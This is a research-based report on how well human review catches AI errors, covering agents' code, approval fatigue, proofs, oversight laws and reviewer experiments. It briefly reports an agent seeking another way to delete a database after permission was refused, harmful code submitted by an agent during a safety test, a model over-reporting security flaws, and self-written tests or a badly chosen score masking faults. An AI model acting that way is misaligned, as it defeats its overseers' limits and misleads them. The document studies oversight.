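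Evidence conflicts on how often people review agents' code in open-source projects. *Who Finishes the Job?* (2026) cites a finding that 61.4% of agents' pull requests (proposed code changes) had no record of human review. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (Agarwal, Miller and colleagues, 2026) covers only agents' pull requests that were merged. It reports that the share without human review fell from over 50% in mid-2025 to about 14% by early 2026, close to the rate for code written by people.

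The apparent recovery depends on who counts as a reviewer. In 40.1% of the agents' pull requests, the only person who examined the code was the developer who had set the agent to work, compared with 21.5% for human-written code. Agents' code receives more independent review than people's code if that developer counts as a reviewer, but less if the developer counts as the author. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) similarly cites research in which people often steered the agent instead of independently reviewing its code.

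The reviews may also become less thorough. *Habituation at the Gate* (Yu, Jia and colleagues, 2026) studied 400 people who had each reviewed at least ten agent pull requests over seven months of 2025. Between the earlier and later halves of each person's reviews, the approval rate rose from 30.1% to 36.8%. Between the first and last tenths, it rose by 14.5 percentage points, and the number of comments on specific lines fell by 22%. Approvals of human-written code in the same projects fell over the period, so the reviewers were not becoming more lenient in general. A follow-up, *Beyond Lexical Metrics* (2026), found the same divergence but used the same collection of pull requests, so it is not independent confirmation.

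Yu and colleagues think habit best explains the pattern, but they had no measure of the code's quality. If the agents improved during 2025, reviewers would probably have approved more and found less to comment on. Both results could be true, because more pull requests could get a review while each review contains less criticism.

None of this research shows how long people spend reading. In Yu and colleagues' data, the median time from opening a pull request to its review rose from 3.9 to 13.5 hours, but most of that was probably waiting. Studies also disagree about the amount of discussion. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five agents drew more comments than people's did, while Agarwal, Miller and colleagues found that agents' code drew less discussion.

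The number of defects that get past reviewers is also unknown. *Securing AI-Generated Code* (2026) cites a scan of 7,703 AI-written files in public projects that found at least one recognisable security weakness in 12.1% of them. The scan does not show whether anyone had reviewed the files, or how many weaknesses reviewers had already removed. *Who Finishes the Job?* cites a study that found programmers later change agents' code less often than people's code, but a larger share of the changes to agents' code are corrections.

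Human reviewers do stop some serious problems. In 2026, a volunteer maintainer of an open-source project rejected harmful code that an AI agent submitted during a UK government safety test, according to AISI's *Incident Report*.

Automated reviewers need checking too. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of research on AI programming, describes how Anthropic's Mythos model examined curl, a widely used tool for transferring data, in May 2026. The model reported five security flaws as confirmed, but curl's maintainers, who know the program well, rejected four of them after review.

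### Amazon's case against constant approval

According to The Next Web, Eric Brandwine, a vice president at Amazon Security, argues that people who repeatedly approve an agent's actions start well but are soon "doing a poor job". He compares them to nurses who run to every alarm on their first day but, after weeks of false alarms, miss a real emergency. The comparison is only an analogy, but Anthropic's testers also refused fewer dangerous commands later in their sessions.

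Brandwine proposes "accountability end to end". Each agent at Amazon has its own identity, and the logs record which person it was acting for. If an agent causes an outage, the person who deployed it is responsible, even if nobody approved the step that caused it. Amazon also limits what each agent can do, with fixed bans on destructive actions and narrower permissions for each task.

A ban on deleting a database can prevent the loss, while accountability through a log only lets people find out afterwards whom to ask about it. Responsibility may make engineers more careful about the permissions they grant. But if they can't foresee what the agent will do with those permissions, they are close to the position of the people in Elish's moral crumple zone. Brandwine says that an agent trying to delete and rebuild a database may look for another way to do so after the system refuses permission,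 and that explaining to the agent why the deletion would cause harm worked much better.

Amazon also has a financial interest in the argument. Hembree (2026) points out in *Why Amazon Says Human-in-the-Loop AI Oversight Is Failing* that the company sells the services businesses use to run agents, and that businesses can run far more agents if nobody has to approve each action.

Amazon still uses human review in its own work. It added reviews by senior engineers after incidents linked to AI-assisted changes, according to Wharton's *Developments in Accountable AI*. Amazon said that only one of the incidents directly involved AI, and that an engineer had followed inaccurate advice that an agent took from an outdated internal page. Amazon's cloud business, AWS, advises customers to require approval of pull requests before code goes live. In separate guidance, AWS tells them to keep asking for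 approval of high-risk operations and never to approve a whole class of future actions without limits. So Amazon objects to having people approve a stream of small actions, but it wants them to examine the changes that matter most.

### Tests instead of reading

Code is unusual because a program can check much of it. Reid and colleagues note that errors in software tend to show up quickly, whereas a qualified lawyer has to judge whether legal work is right. A method that lets one engineer supervise a lot of code may therefore be useless for contracts or refund decisions.

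The most common automatic check is a test, which runs the program on a chosen input and compares the result with the expected one. In *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (July 2026), Jarred Sumner describes moving Bun, a tool for running JavaScript programs, to the programming language Rust. The original had about 535,000 lines, and one engineer supervising Claude finished the work in 11 days. Someone reading 500 lines an hour, eight hours a day, would need about 134 working days to read that much code once.

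Tests suit a rewrite particularly well because the old program already shows what the new one should do. An engineer can run the same tests on both, then spend time investigating any differences and checking the parts of the program that the tests don't cover. A new feature has no old version to compare it with, so somebody has to decide what the right result is.

If an agent writes the tests for its own code, the tests may not be an independent check. Suppose a refund office allows claims within 30 days of delivery, but an agent writing its software counts from the date of purchase. The agent will probably make the same mistake in the test. If so, the code will pass, and the office will refuse valid claims made more than 30 days after purchase. *Vibe Coding* reports that AI-written tests often run and pass but are worse than human-written ones at exposing faults. A large number of passing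 tests may therefore give an engineer false confidence.

A numerical target can serve the same purpose as a test. Nuro's overnight agents try to improve scores that measure how well the company's driving software performs, and they use the scores to tell whether each change helped. This works if a better score means better driving. Someone has to check that, because an agent could raise a badly chosen score by making the software worse at something the score doesn't measure.

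### Proofs, and what they leave for people to judge

A test covers only the inputs someone chose. Formal verification uses a mathematical proof to show that a program has some property for every input the proof covers. A separate program checks each step of the proof, so nobody has to read the proof or trust the AI that wrote it.

Such proofs used to take too much expert work for most software. Verifying seL4, the core of an operating system, took 20 person-years. In *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026), Anthropic described a project with its partner Theorem in which Claude wrote proofs of security properties for 123 open-source libraries. Claude sometimes had to fix bugs in the code first.

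A proof checker is a much better replacement for reading the code than a quick human approval, because a human reviewer may be tired or assume that the code is probably fine. But the checker verifies only the stated claim. One of the proofs shows that certain test programs, built from a library for a type of computer chip, can't crash with a memory error. It covers only programs that do one thing at a time and inputs up to a set size, and it doesn't show that the library gives the right answers.

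People therefore still have to judge the specification, the statement of what the program should do. Suppose the refund office proves that its software never pays more than the price on the receipt. Software that refused every claim would satisfy that rule, and so would software that paid the full price on a forged receipt. The proof would be correct in both cases, but the rule would leave out most of what the office wanted.

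A specification can also state the wrong rule precisely. Robodebt's programmers could have proved that their software averaged incomes exactly as instructed, and the debts would still have been wrong. To find the error, a reviewer needed to know how the benefits worked but did not need to read any code.

A specification is usually much shorter than the program, so a person has a better chance of reading it carefully. But its most important mistake may be an omission, which the text won't show. An engineer who asks an agent to propose the specification may also adopt its choices, as the analysts who worked with an AI agent mostly adopted the methods it favoured. The refund office would do better to have someone who handles complaints write down what the software must never do before the agent suggests a list.

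## Do laws that require human review produce a working check?

A law that requires human review can't easily make the reviewer good at finding errors. Green (2021), in *The flaws of policies requiring human oversight of government algorithms*, surveyed 41 laws, proposals, guidance documents and other texts on how people should oversee government algorithms. Twenty restrict fully automated decisions, 14 stress human discretion, and seven require human involvement to be "meaningful".

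Four laws from the EU, the UK and California each describe the human role differently, but none expressly requires an organisation to measure how many errors its reviewers catch.

### When does a decision count as automated?

Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, gives people the right not to be subject to a decision "based solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. Refusing a loan usually has such an effect, but refusing a $20 refund probably doesn't. *Your rights in relation to automated decision making, including profiling*, a guide from Ireland's Data Protection Commission, lists three exceptions: the person expressly consents, the decision is necessary for a contract, or a law authorises it. Even then, the organisation must protect the person's interests, for instance by letting them ask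 for a human to intervene.

The word "solely" gives organisations a reason to add a reviewer who approves everything. European regulators have tried to prevent this. Green cites their guidance that a token gesture does not count as human involvement, and that a reviewer needs the authority and competence to change the decision.

The EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) went further in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), a case about Schufa, a German company that scores how likely people are to repay their debts. The court held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. Schufa had argued that it only supplied scores and that the banks decided whom to lend to. Cloisters' *CJEU's first ruling on Article 22 GDPR* quotes the court's observation that a low score led banks to refuse a loan "in almost all cases".

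Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* explains that the court wanted to avoid a gap in protection. If only the bank's refusal counted as a decision, Schufa could treat its score as mere preparation, and the rules on automated decisions would not cover the step that settled the result. According to Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?*, the court also read Article 22 as a general prohibition, so a person doesn't have to invoke it. The court left a German court to decide whether an exception in national law covered Schufa's scoring.

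The ruling makes it harder to avoid Article 22 by putting an employee between the score and the customer. But "strongly" sets no numerical threshold, and how often people agree with a score is a poor measure of how much they rely on it. A loan officer who reads every file and agrees with an accurate score may refuse the same people as one who follows the score without opening a file.

Judging reviewers by how often they disagree with the algorithm can make decisions worse. Green notes that some regulators' guidance treats a decision as fully automated if reviewers agree with the algorithm too often. Suppose the refund office told its clerks to overrule 5% of decisions to show their independence. The model makes 100 errors in 10,000 claims, so at least 400 of the 500 overrides would reverse correct decisions.

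Article 22 could still change. The European Commission proposed moving away from a prohibition with limited exceptions, according to *The Digital Omnibus* (2026) by EDRi, a network of digital rights groups that opposes the change. EDRi also reports that an early draft by the member states dropped the proposal. The member states agreed their position on the wider package on October 21, 2026 (Council of the EU, *Digital rulebook*, 2026). They still have to negotiate a final text (White, *EU member states finalize negotiating stance on Digital Omnibus*), so the existing article applies for now.

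### What the AI Act expects of an overseer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act deals with oversight more directly. It covers "high-risk" systems, which include many of those used in hiring, education and access to essential services. Suppliers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's abilities and limits, interpret its output, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the Act names explicitly.

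Laws rarely name a psychological bias, but making people aware of a bias is a weak remedy for it. Skitka's students knew that the gauges were always right and still followed an aid that contradicted the gauges. A supplier could warn about automation bias in the manual and teach every overseer about it without reducing the number of errors they accept.

Article 14 sets a stricter rule for systems that identify people from a distance by their faces or other physical traits. In general, at least two competent people must separately confirm a match before anyone acts on it. But the second confirmation adds little if both people mistake the same lookalike for the right person.

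These duties don't apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) postponed them from August 2, 2026, partly because the technical standards that suppliers need were late. They will now apply from December 2, 2027 to systems used in fields such as employment, education and migration, which Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* calls "stand-alone systems". They will apply to AI built into regulated products from August 2, 2028.

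If a system is in use before the deadline, such as a bank's credit-scoring system, the high-risk rules will apply to it only if its design later changes significantly. Older systems intended for public authorities must comply by August 2, 2030, even if their design doesn't change. The amendments also relaxed a general duty to train staff, so organisations no longer have to ensure a sufficient level of "AI literacy" and only have to take measures to support its development.

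### Meaningful involvement in the UK and California

The UK inherited Article 22 when it left the EU, then replaced it through the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025. EdLaw's *Automated individual decision-making* lists the replacements as Articles 22A to 22D. A decision now counts as solely automated if there is no "meaningful human involvement" in taking it. According to Mishcon de Reya's *Article 22A*, anyone applying this test must consider, among other things, how far the decision depends on profiling. Profiling is the automated use of personal data to assess or predict something about a person, such as their reliability as a borrower.

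This wording rules out a purely formal approval more clearly than "solely" did, but the UK also made automated decisions easier to justify. Organisations may now automate most significant decisions if they tell the people affected, let them respond and contest the result, and provide human intervention on request. Stricter limits remain for decisions that use sensitive data, such as health records. So for most companies, the test mainly determines whether they owe people these safeguards.

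California's SB 1120, which took effect on January 1, 2025, bars health insurers' software from denying, delaying or changing care on grounds of medical necessity. Only a licensed physician or another qualified health professional may do so, and they must first consider the treating doctor's recommendation, the patient's clinical history and their individual circumstances. A company doctor who signed a batch of such refusals without seeing any records, as former Cigna employees described, would not meet that standard.

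An inspector can check compliance with this rule more easily than with one that calls for "meaningful" review, because computer logs can show whether the doctor opened the record, though not whether the doctor thought about it. SB 1120 also requires insurers to review the software's performance and outcomes periodically, but it doesn't require a similar review of the doctors. The law can't protect everyone in California, because many large employers pay their staff's medical bills themselves under plans that federal law governs.

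### Green's case against relying on oversight

Green argues that people generally can't do what policies requiring human review expect of them, and that these policies make it easier for governments to adopt bad systems.

The first argument applies even to people with real authority. Police in London who checked matches from a live facial recognition system judged them correct three times as often as they were. American judges often overrule software that estimates a defendant's risk, but mainly to detain people it recommends releasing. They have also treated Black defendants more harshly than white defendants with the same risk score. Detaining more people than the software recommends isn't necessarily a mistake, since a judge may have information the software lacks, but the racial difference is much harder to defend.

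Policies that require "meaningful" oversight usually call for reviewers to be free to disagree with the system, understand how it works, and weigh all the relevant information. Green finds problems with each. People who are free to disagree often do so in the wrong cases. Explanations can make them more likely to trust wrong answers. And in experiments, people who saw a risk score gave risk more weight than other considerations, often without realising it.

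Green goes too far in suggesting that people can't oversee algorithms reliably in general. Green acknowledges the Allegheny hotline, where workers resisted many wrong scores, and the breast-screening trials have since shown that a well-designed combination of people and AI can work. The Parliament Magazine's *AI Act should mandate human oversight tests* gives other examples of successful oversight, such as drivers who took over from self-driving cars in time. But success in one setting is little evidence of success in another, so Green is right that an agency should have to show that its own reviewers can do the job.

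The second argument is that officials who expect a person to catch a tool's errors may not check whether the tool is good enough to use. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court allowed judges to consult a risk score called COMPAS when sentencing, provided they used their own discretion. It upheld one man's sentence partly because the judge would have imposed the same sentence without the score. Green objects that a score can improve sentencing only by changing some sentences, so a score that can't change any has no purpose. By relying on the judge's discretion, the court avoided deciding whether the score was good enough to influence a prison term.

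Human oversight can also shift blame. After a wrong facial recognition match led to the arrest of an innocent man in Detroit, the companies behind the software blamed the officers who had used it. The police chief, who had also said that the system was wrong 96% of the time, blamed "sloppy" investigative work. The officers deserved some criticism, but the chief and the companies had chosen to give them such an unreliable tool. This is close to Elish's moral crumple zone, with the added problem that an official policy assigns the person that role in advance.

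Better reviewers wouldn't solve every problem either. An officer who rejected every false match would prevent wrongful arrests, but would have no say in whether the police should scan the faces of everyone in a crowd.

### Making the institution prove its case

Green would require an agency that wants to use an algorithm to justify that use. The agency would first ask whether the use is unacceptable no matter how accurate the algorithm is. If not, it would consider how much individual judgment the decision needs and how trustworthy the algorithm is.

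A trustworthy algorithm could make most decisions that need little judgment, and too much human involvement might make those decisions worse. People should decide without the algorithm if the decision needs a lot of judgment and the algorithm is unreliable. In cases between these two, people should also decide without the algorithm unless experiments show that it helps them.

If people and the algorithm would work together, the agency would test the combination before using it. Green suggests starting with volunteers, because such experiments are quick and cheap, and then testing the staff who would do the work. The agency would also plan how to monitor those staff afterwards, for instance by comparing overrides across racial groups. It would publish its evidence and wait for approval from the public or an elected body. Cambridge, Massachusetts, already has a similar procedure for surveillance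 technology. City departments there can't use such technology until the city council has discussed and approved it.

This approach would address a weakness that all four laws share, but it depends on honest and competent evidence. Officials misled the Ombudsman who examined Robodebt, and an agency determined to use a system could also design an experiment to favor it. Publishing the evidence would help, because outsiders could repeat the calculations. Testing every update would also be expensive, and Green would require the procedure only for high-stakes uses. The proposal covers governments, so a regulator would have to take the council's place for banks and insurers.

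### An experiment with biased and fair AI

The European Commission's Joint Research Centre tested whether reviewers prevent discrimination, one of the main dangers the AI Act expects them to reduce. *Understanding the Impact of Human Oversight on Discriminatory Outcomes in AI-Supported Decision-Making*, by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues, describes the experiment, which began with 528 people recruited in Italy and Germany as job and loan applicants. Each applicant added up as many sets of four numbers as they could in five minutes. Each also received a loan of 100 points, which grew to 300, and chose how many points to return to the lender.

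The researchers used these results to train two kinds of AI. The "generic" AI used gender and nationality, and favoured men and Germans. The "fair" AI used neither.

Then 1,411 professionals in human resources and banking each chose one applicant from each of 12 pairs, and their pay depended on how well one of their chosen applicants had performed. About a third had no AI, a third had the fair AI and a third had the generic one. The researchers told the last group that relying on their AI might lead them to discriminate.

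The professionals were no less likely to follow the generic AI than the fair one. Those without AI favoured women and Germans. With the fair AI, the preference for women disappeared, while with the generic AI it became a preference for men. The generic AI also made people less likely to choose Italians. German professionals remained biased against Italians even with the fair AI, so reviewers can bring back a bias that designers kept out of the software.

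The fuller report by Gaudeul, Arrigoni and colleagues (2025), in *The Impact of Human-AI Interaction on Discrimination*, compares the professionals' results with what they would have achieved by always following the AI:

| | Lending: points returned | Hiring: correct sums |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals without AI | 109.1 | 59.1 |
| Professionals with the fair AI | 107.2 | 59.9 |
| Always following the fair AI | 114.9 | 61.2 |
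| Professionals with the generic AI | 109.8 | 59.9 |
| Always following the generic AI | 119.8 | 64.8 |

Even when the AI most strongly favored one applicant, people chose that applicant only about 55% of the time. They ignored the AI often enough to lose nearly all the benefit of its predictions, but it still changed whom they discriminated against. A regulator who saw only how often they disagreed with the AI might have mistaken them for independent reviewers.

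The AI's advantage may be smaller than it appears in the table, because the researchers did not test the AI on a separate set of applicants. The professionals also had little chance to use their skills, since the job they were choosing applicants for was adding numbers. Without AI, they did no better than chance. Experienced recruiters who had met the applicants might have been better at resisting bad advice.

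The 13 professionals who were interviewed generally put their employer's interests ahead of their own view of fairness, and wanted clearer guidance on when to overrule the AI. An overseer with full legal authority to reject a recommendation may therefore still follow it because the company seems to want it. Gaudeul and colleagues recommend monitoring the final decisions for bias, in addition to checking the AI and relying on individual reviewers.

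### Reasons for review other than accuracy

Some arguments for these laws hold even if reviewers catch few errors. Thomas Helbing's legal guide *Automated individual decision-making (Article 22 GDPR)* links Article 22 to human dignity because the provision protects people from becoming the mere object of a machine's decision. *Better together*, an article on the AI Act, traces a link between human intervention and fairness to rulings of the EU's Court of Justice, including the Schufa ruling.

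Someone who loses a benefit may reasonably want to explain their situation to a person who can understand it, even if the decision stays the same. They may also want someone to give reasons for the decision and take responsibility for it. A reviewer doesn't have to be more accurate than the machine to meet these needs, but must listen and have the power to change the decision. A clerk who clicks "approve" after a few seconds hasn't listened to the applicant or explained the decision.

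The right to contest a decision also brings in information that a routine reviewer lacks. Suppose 40 of the refund model's 100 weekly errors are wrong refusals, and half of the customers wrongly refused complain, along with 80 whose refusals were correct. A clerk who spends half an hour on each complaint needs 50 hours a week, compared with the 350 hours that ten clerks spend checking every claim. If the customers' bank statements and explanations let the clerk correct all 20 of the contested wrong refusals, those customers get their refunds, but the catch rate is still only 20%.

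Review that depends on a complaint does nothing for the 20 who never complain, and it misses wrongful payments because nobody complains about receiving one. Green also points out that people must suffer the harm before they can contest it, and must then know their rights and have the means to use them. Few of Cigna's patients were likely to appeal, and many of the people Michigan accused of fraud never replied.

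These reasons support giving people access to a capable person more strongly than they support having someone sign off on every decision. An organisation could let software decide routine cases and still give anyone affected a real hearing, as long as it suspended serious consequences until the hearing was over. Under Robodebt, that would have meant putting a phone number on the letter, having someone answer who could obtain the recipient's payroll records, and collecting no money in the meantime.

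## Which changes to the review step help people catch more errors?

An organisation that has to keep a reviewer can still change what the reviewer sees, when they see it and which cases they get. Researchers have tested some of these changes in experiments, while others are only proposals.

| Change | Evidence so far |
|---|---|
| Reviewers judge before they see the AI's answer | Several experiments, with mixed results |
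| The AI explains its answer | Many experiments; it helps mainly when it makes checking easier |
| The AI gives sources | One large experiment, with a modest benefit |
| The AI gives the case for and against its answer | Small experiments, with no clear gain in accuracy |
| Software decides which cases go to people | Promising calculations on past cases |
| People write rules for where the AI may act | One experiment, with a benefit that depended on the model |
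| The organisation plants known errors and gives feedback | Routine use in airports, but its effect on real threats is hard to measure |
| Reviewers make fewer but larger decisions | Mostly a proposal |
| Reviewers get more time, source material and power | Indirect evidence |

### Judging before seeing the AI's answer

*To Trust or to Think* (Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos, 2021) tested three kinds of cognitive forcing. Participants looked at pictures of meals and had to replace the ingredient highest in carbohydrates with a low-carbohydrate one that tasted similar. A simulated AI suggested replacements and gave reasons, but in a quarter of cases it overlooked the ingredient highest in carbohydrates. Some participants saw the AI's suggestion at once. Others had to make their own choice, wait 30 seconds, or click a button before they saw it.

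The table shows how often the 199 participants picked the right ingredient to remove.

| | All meals | Meals where the AI was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No AI | 42% | 49% |
| Suggestion shown at once | 56% | 8% |
| Cognitive forcing | 57% | 27% |

Forcing more than tripled the share of the AI's errors that people corrected, but hardly changed their overall accuracy. The averages imply that it also led people to override the AI more often when it was right, which lowered their accuracy in those cases from about 72% to 67%. If both effects stayed the same size, forcing would improve overall accuracy only if the AI was wrong more than about a fifth of the time. It could still be worthwhile with a better AI if missed errors do much more harm than overriding correct answers.

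The three kinds of forcing had similar effects, so deciding first was not clearly better than waiting 30 seconds. People who enjoy demanding mental work benefited more. When the AI was wrong, the share of them who found the best replacement rose from 2% to 11%. Among the others, it rose from 3% to 6%, which could be chance.

People also handled the AI's errors best with the designs they liked and trusted least. In Communications of the ACM's *Accepting AI's Suggestions Is Harder When You Think*, the researcher Riva suggests that professionals may put up with such designs when the stakes are high, but that people usually abandon consumer products that demand mental effort.

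Later results are less encouraging. *AI Watchdog* (2026) cites an experiment with 373 participants in which three kinds of forcing failed to reduce the AI's influence on judgments about psychiatric patients' risk of violence. In the heart-sound trial, doctors who judged first did no better overall than those who saw the AI's answer first. Schlicker and colleagues suggest that judging first might still help doctors keep their diagnostic skills, even if it catches no more errors.

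A reviewer can also think about an AI's plan before accepting the result. In *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans*, Ghosh, Sarkar and colleagues (2026) asked 214 people to review an AI's plans and drafts for five writing tasks, three of which contained a planted error. One group answered questions about the assumptions behind the plan, another considered what would happen if a step changed, a third did both, and a control group did neither.

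The group that examined assumptions accepted the fewest flawed drafts, but the difference was statistically significant only compared with the "what if" group, not the control group. The paper still presents this as a success. After adjustment for differences between participants and tasks, the accuracy results were even in the opposite direction. Participants considered the "what if" questions more helpful, although the people who answered them accepted flawed drafts most often, so a company that chose between the two designs by staff preference would probably have picked the worse one.

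Judging first can help only if the reviewer can form a useful opinion and doesn't drop it when the AI disagrees. An office could address the second problem by having someone else settle disagreements. German breast screening does something similar with its consensus conferences. In the refund office, a second clerk could decide the claims where the first clerk and the AI disagree, without knowing who gave which answer. This would take far more than two minutes per claim, since the first clerk would have to work through every file.

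### Explanations that make checking easier

An explanation might expose a mistake in the AI's reasoning, or it might make a wrong answer more convincing. *Does the Whole Exceed its Parts?* (Bansal and colleagues, 2020) tested whether explanations helped people more than a score showing the AI's confidence did on its own. About 100 people in each group judged whether beer reviews were positive or negative. The AI was right 84% of the time, and people working alone were right 82% of the time. People who saw the AI's answer and its confidence score were right 89% of the time. Those who also saw an explanation were right 88% of the time, a difference small enough to be chance.

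Bansal and colleagues found no significant gain from explanations in book reviews or law-school admission questions either. Explanations of the AI's chosen answer tended to help when that answer was right and hurt when it was wrong. Replacing the AI's explanations with human-written ones made no significant difference. Every group with AI saw confidence scores, so the experiment doesn't show whether the scores helped.

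Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, argue that many explanations fail because checking them takes about as much work as doing the task. They tested this using mazes with four possible exits. A simulated AI named the right exit 80% of the time, and some participants also saw its route highlighted on the maze. When the AI was wrong, the highlighted route went through a wall.

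The highlighted route reduced the share of wrong answers that people accepted in the largest mazes, which had 50 squares on each side, but not in small and medium-sized ones. Solving such a large maze takes a long time, while following a coloured line until it crosses a wall is much quicker. Written directions ("left, up, right") contained the same information but worked no better than no explanation, presumably because people had to trace each step themselves.

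In another test, the route turned blue after it crossed a wall, and none of the 15 participants accepted a wrong answer. People also accepted fewer wrong answers when each correct maze earned them 50 cents instead of one cent. These results support the idea that reviewers weigh the effort of checking against what they gain from it.

But the researchers put a visible mistake in every wrong explanation, and a real AI's wrong explanations may not contain one. The refund software could show the clerk two mismatched dates side by side, but if its explanation was that "the receipt appears genuine", the clerk would still have to call the shop to check.

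### What helps people check a language model

Language models usually give reasons without being asked. *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) tested whether reasons and links to sources help people tell good answers from bad ones. In total, 308 people answered difficult factual questions after reading a language model's response. The table shows how often their answers matched the model's.

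| The response contained | When the model was right | When the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Only an answer | 67.2% | 78.2% |
| An explanation | 78.2% | 82.8% |
| Sources | 73.4% | 68.2% |
| An explanation and sources | 79.9% | 76.9% |

Explanations made people agree with the model more often, whether it was right or wrong. Sources made them agree more with right answers and less with wrong ones. Even with sources alone, people agreed with more than two-thirds of the wrong answers. The researchers chose questions that most people get wrong, so some participants would have given the same wrong answer without the model.

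The best design depends on how often the model is wrong. Adding an explanation to the sources raised people's accuracy by 6.5 percentage points when the model was right and lowered it by 8.7 points when it was wrong. If those effects held elsewhere, the explanation would improve overall accuracy with any model that was wrong less than about 43% of the time. An organisation that mainly wanted to catch the model's errors would still do better without it.

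Sources can't help much if people don't open them, and 189 of the 308 participants never did. When the model was wrong, people who opened a source answered correctly 37% of the time, compared with 24% for those who didn't, though the people who clicked may have been more careful anyway. The sources in the study were real and mostly relevant, whereas language models sometimes cite pages that don't exist or don't support their claims.

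*Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) points out that the explanations in this experiment did not show how the sources supported the answer, so readers had to work that out themselves. Quoting the relevant sentence next to each claim might make checking easier, as the highlighted route did in the mazes. Kim and colleagues also found that people agreed with 70% of wrong answers when the explanation contradicted itself, compared with 83% when it was consistent. They suggest that software could flag such contradictions for readers.

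Showing more of the model's reasoning has drawbacks. In *When the Chain Breaks* (2026), people who looked for mistakes in step-by-step reasoning said it was too long, repetitive and hard to follow. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) compared several layouts for the reasoning, and the ones participants rated best for checking had the highest rates of false alarms, in which people reported an error in correct reasoning. As with the questions about plans, people's preferences were a poor guide to what helped them.

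### Showing the case for each option

Cognitive forcing and ordinary explanations both leave the reviewer with a single recommendation to accept or reject. Miller (2023) proposes in *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* that the AI instead give the evidence for and against each option without recommending one. The refund software would list the signs that a receipt is genuine and the signs that it is forged, and the clerk would weigh them.

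Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026), in *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, tested a related design that showed people a model's answer with arguments for and against it. High-school graduates judged answers to problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam that most of them could not solve alone. Half of the answers were wrong. The figures below for accepted answers are calculated from the paper's published accuracy and acceptance rates.

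| What people saw with the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted | Correct judgments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% | 53.8% |
| Arguments for it | 75% | 58% | 58.3% |
| Arguments for and against it | 68% | 47% | 60.4% |
| The model's full reasoning | 76% | 55% | 60.4% |

People who saw both sides accepted the fewest wrong answers. Palod and colleagues conclude that only this design improved people's ability to tell right from wrong answers. But people who saw the model's full reasoning made just as many correct judgments. Each group had only 25 people, who each judged eight answers, so even the 6.6-percentage-point gap between people who saw both sides and people who saw no explanation could easily be due to chance.

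Bansal and colleagues had tried something similar with the reviews, highlighting the evidence for both the positive and the negative reading. People relied on the AI less both when it was wrong and when it was right, and their overall accuracy did not improve. Giving both sides therefore seems most useful where accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. It could also mislead people if a language model can make a weak case look as strong as a good one.

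### Letting software choose who decides

The changes so far try to make a person better at judging the AI's answer. Another approach is to give people only the cases they are likely to judge better than the AI. Ordinary selective referral sends people the cases on which the AI is unsure. "Learning to defer" also takes into account how well people do on those cases. Leaving aside differences in the cost of errors, the software should refer a case only when

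AI's error rate on such cases > person's error rate on such cases

If reviews are expensive, the gap has to be large enough to pay for the person's time.

Suppose the refund office sorts 10,000 past claims by the AI's confidence and compares the AI's decisions with those of clerks who decided the same claims without seeing the AI's decisions.

| AI's confidence | Claims | AI's errors | Clerks' errors | Who should decide |
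|---|---|---|---|---|
| High | 7,000 | 210 | 420 | AI |
| Medium | 2,000 | 500 | 200 | Clerk |
| Low | 1,000 | 290 | 350 | AI |

The AI alone would make 1,000 errors and the clerks alone 970. Sending clerks all medium- and low-confidence claims would leave 760 errors. Sending them only the medium-confidence claims would leave 700, with a third fewer reviews. The low-confidence claims might involve damaged receipts that neither the AI nor the clerks can read. If so, the office would do better to ask the customer for another copy.

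In medicine, researchers at Google and elsewhere built a system of this kind called CoDoC, which Dvijotham, Winkens and colleagues describe in *Enhancing the reliability and accuracy of AI-enabled diagnosis*. It works alongside an existing diagnostic AI. According to Maginative's *Google Proposes CoDoC, a Medical AI that Knows When to Defer*, hospitals don't have to rebuild that AI, because CoDoC learns from its past decisions and accuracy. In outline, the process has four steps:

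1. The hospital collects past cases with the AI's confidence score, the clinicians' opinion and the correct diagnosis.
2. CoDoC compares how accurate the AI and the clinicians were at different confidence scores.
3. It learns the range of scores in which the clinicians did better.
4. For each new patient, it accepts the AI's result if the score falls outside that range, and otherwise leaves the decision to clinicians.

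Google DeepMind (2023) reported that CoDoC reduced false positives by 25% in one test on a large set of UK mammograms. *CT-based artificial intelligence system complementing deep learning model and radiologist* describes a similar system for judging liver scarring. The AI was better than radiologists at recognising early scarring but worse at recognising cirrhosis, the most severe stage. Combining the two reduced the need for radiologists' assessments by 74% to 92%.

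Google DeepMind describes the medical settings it studied as hypothetical. Calculations on past cases assume that clinicians will be as accurate on referred cases as they were in their ordinary work, and only a trial in a working clinic can show whether that is true. Clinicians might do better on referred cases because disease would be more common among them and there would be more time for each. But the cases would also be harder on average, and clinicians would know that the AI had been unsure, which could make them less accurate.

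### When the AI is confidently wrong

People can't correct errors in cases they never see. In the earlier refund example, all 210 errors made with high confidence would remain even if the clerks decided every referred claim correctly.

An AI's confidence scores sometimes show where most of its errors are. In each of the two sets of reviews that Bansal and colleagues used, the AI made eight errors in 50 reviews, seven of them in the half where it was less confident. The researchers had first adjusted the scores to match the AI's actual accuracy, because the raw scores were unreliable. They suggest that people may have found it difficult and slow to spot errors the AI made with very high confidence.

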